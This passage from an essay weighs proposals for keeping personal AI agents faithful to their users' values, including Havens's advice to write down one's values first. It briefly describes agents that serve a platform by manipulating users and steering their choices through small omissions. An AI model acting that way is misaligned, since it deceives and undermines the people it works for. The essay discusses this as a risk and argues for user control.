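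An advocate can also use what it knows about a person to bargain. In one of Krier's examples, a health insurer's agent looks at a person's eating habits and offers a discount if her advocate steers her away from sugary food. A well-off person can refuse, but someone who can't afford the full premium may have to disclose her diet and accept the steering. Krier acknowledges a version of this problem, noting that a poor farmer might sell a factory the right to pollute at a low price because he needs the cash.

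Much depends on whom the agent works for. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) expect that the companies that dominate the internet will by default control the first successful agents. Such an agent would know its user as well as a close friend does and could manipulate her far more precisely than today's adverts can. Switching to a rival agent would also be hard, because it would have to learn about her from scratch. Kapoor and colleagues want agents that serve only the user and run on her own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud, though they concede that nobody has solved the problem of keeping an agent loyal.

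*The Next Paradigm Is User-Centric Agent, Not Platform-Centric Service* (2026) adds that an agent can serve a platform through many small choices that each look reasonable, such as which options it leaves out. The paper proposes that users set objectives and constraints for the agent to enforce.

This gives written values a use that Havens doesn't stress. A woman who has told her agent to prefer local shops can count how often it does. If she keeps her own copy of the statement, she can also take it to a competing service, which makes switching easier.

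### Other conclusions from the same worries

Someone could agree with Havens that machines misread people and still reject his remedy of stating your values in advance. Russell's machines would stay uncertain about what people value and ask when it matters, so people wouldn't have to answer questions that never come up. This works less well when the person has no answer, or when the machine has already influenced the answer before asking.

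Machines could also infer people's values and then show them the result. The grandfather would never write that he sides with whichever child has had the worse day, but he might recognise it. Schrage (2026) argues in *Whose Ally Is Your Agent* that agents that draw out people's commitments and trade-offs may feel slower at first but increase people's agency over time. If the machine asks for the person's own view first, as the researchers who built Day suggested, the person follows Havens's advice one question at a time.

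Where one person's choice affects others, people could settle values together. In Krier's scheme, the law sets the outer limits, each provider adds its own rules, and the individual's preferences govern what is left. Even bargaining between agents requires people to decide some things together first, such as whether they start with a right to make noise or a right to quiet. Havens wants collective decisions too, since he writes about the values society should have as well as those of individuals, but no vote could determine what the man should do with his Saturdays.

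These approaches suit different decisions, so a person could want all of them. She might want the law to govern how her car treats pedestrians, a phone call before the car does anything unusual, and her own statement to determine which charity gets her spare change.

### Why it helps to go first

Havens's prediction that people will end up with no preferences of their own making is the weakest part of his argument. Families, schools and advertisers haven't caused this, and the effect of a single chatbot conversation soon faded. Cosmos Institute's *The Division of Judgment* describes a milder danger, which could happen but is also a forecast. Agents might shape people's choices so thoroughly that people become less able to form their own purposes.

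Stating one's values first can be justified by a smaller claim, that people are bad at remembering what they used to think, as the essay experiment suggested. If the grocery app's customer had written down her values before she started using the app, she could compare them with what she says by the third round and notice the change, whether or not it pleased her.

The strongest version of the argument is therefore less demanding than Havens's. Before relying on a system that will learn about her and influence her, a person has good reason to write a short, dated, private note about what matters to her, including a few reasons and one or two hard choices she has faced. The system should treat any part she shares as evidence, and ask her when her behaviour departs from it. Where other people's safety or rights are at stake, common rules should take priority. If she writes nothing, the system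 should be more careful about guessing.

Such a note can be useful without being complete. The man can write that Saturdays are for his daughter's football matches, except in the month before a product launch. The grandfather can describe two quarrels and how he settled them, without explaining why. The expectant couple can write that they haven't decided how much privacy a teenager should have. If an assistant tells them in fifteen years that they have always believed in privacy for teenagers, they can check the note.
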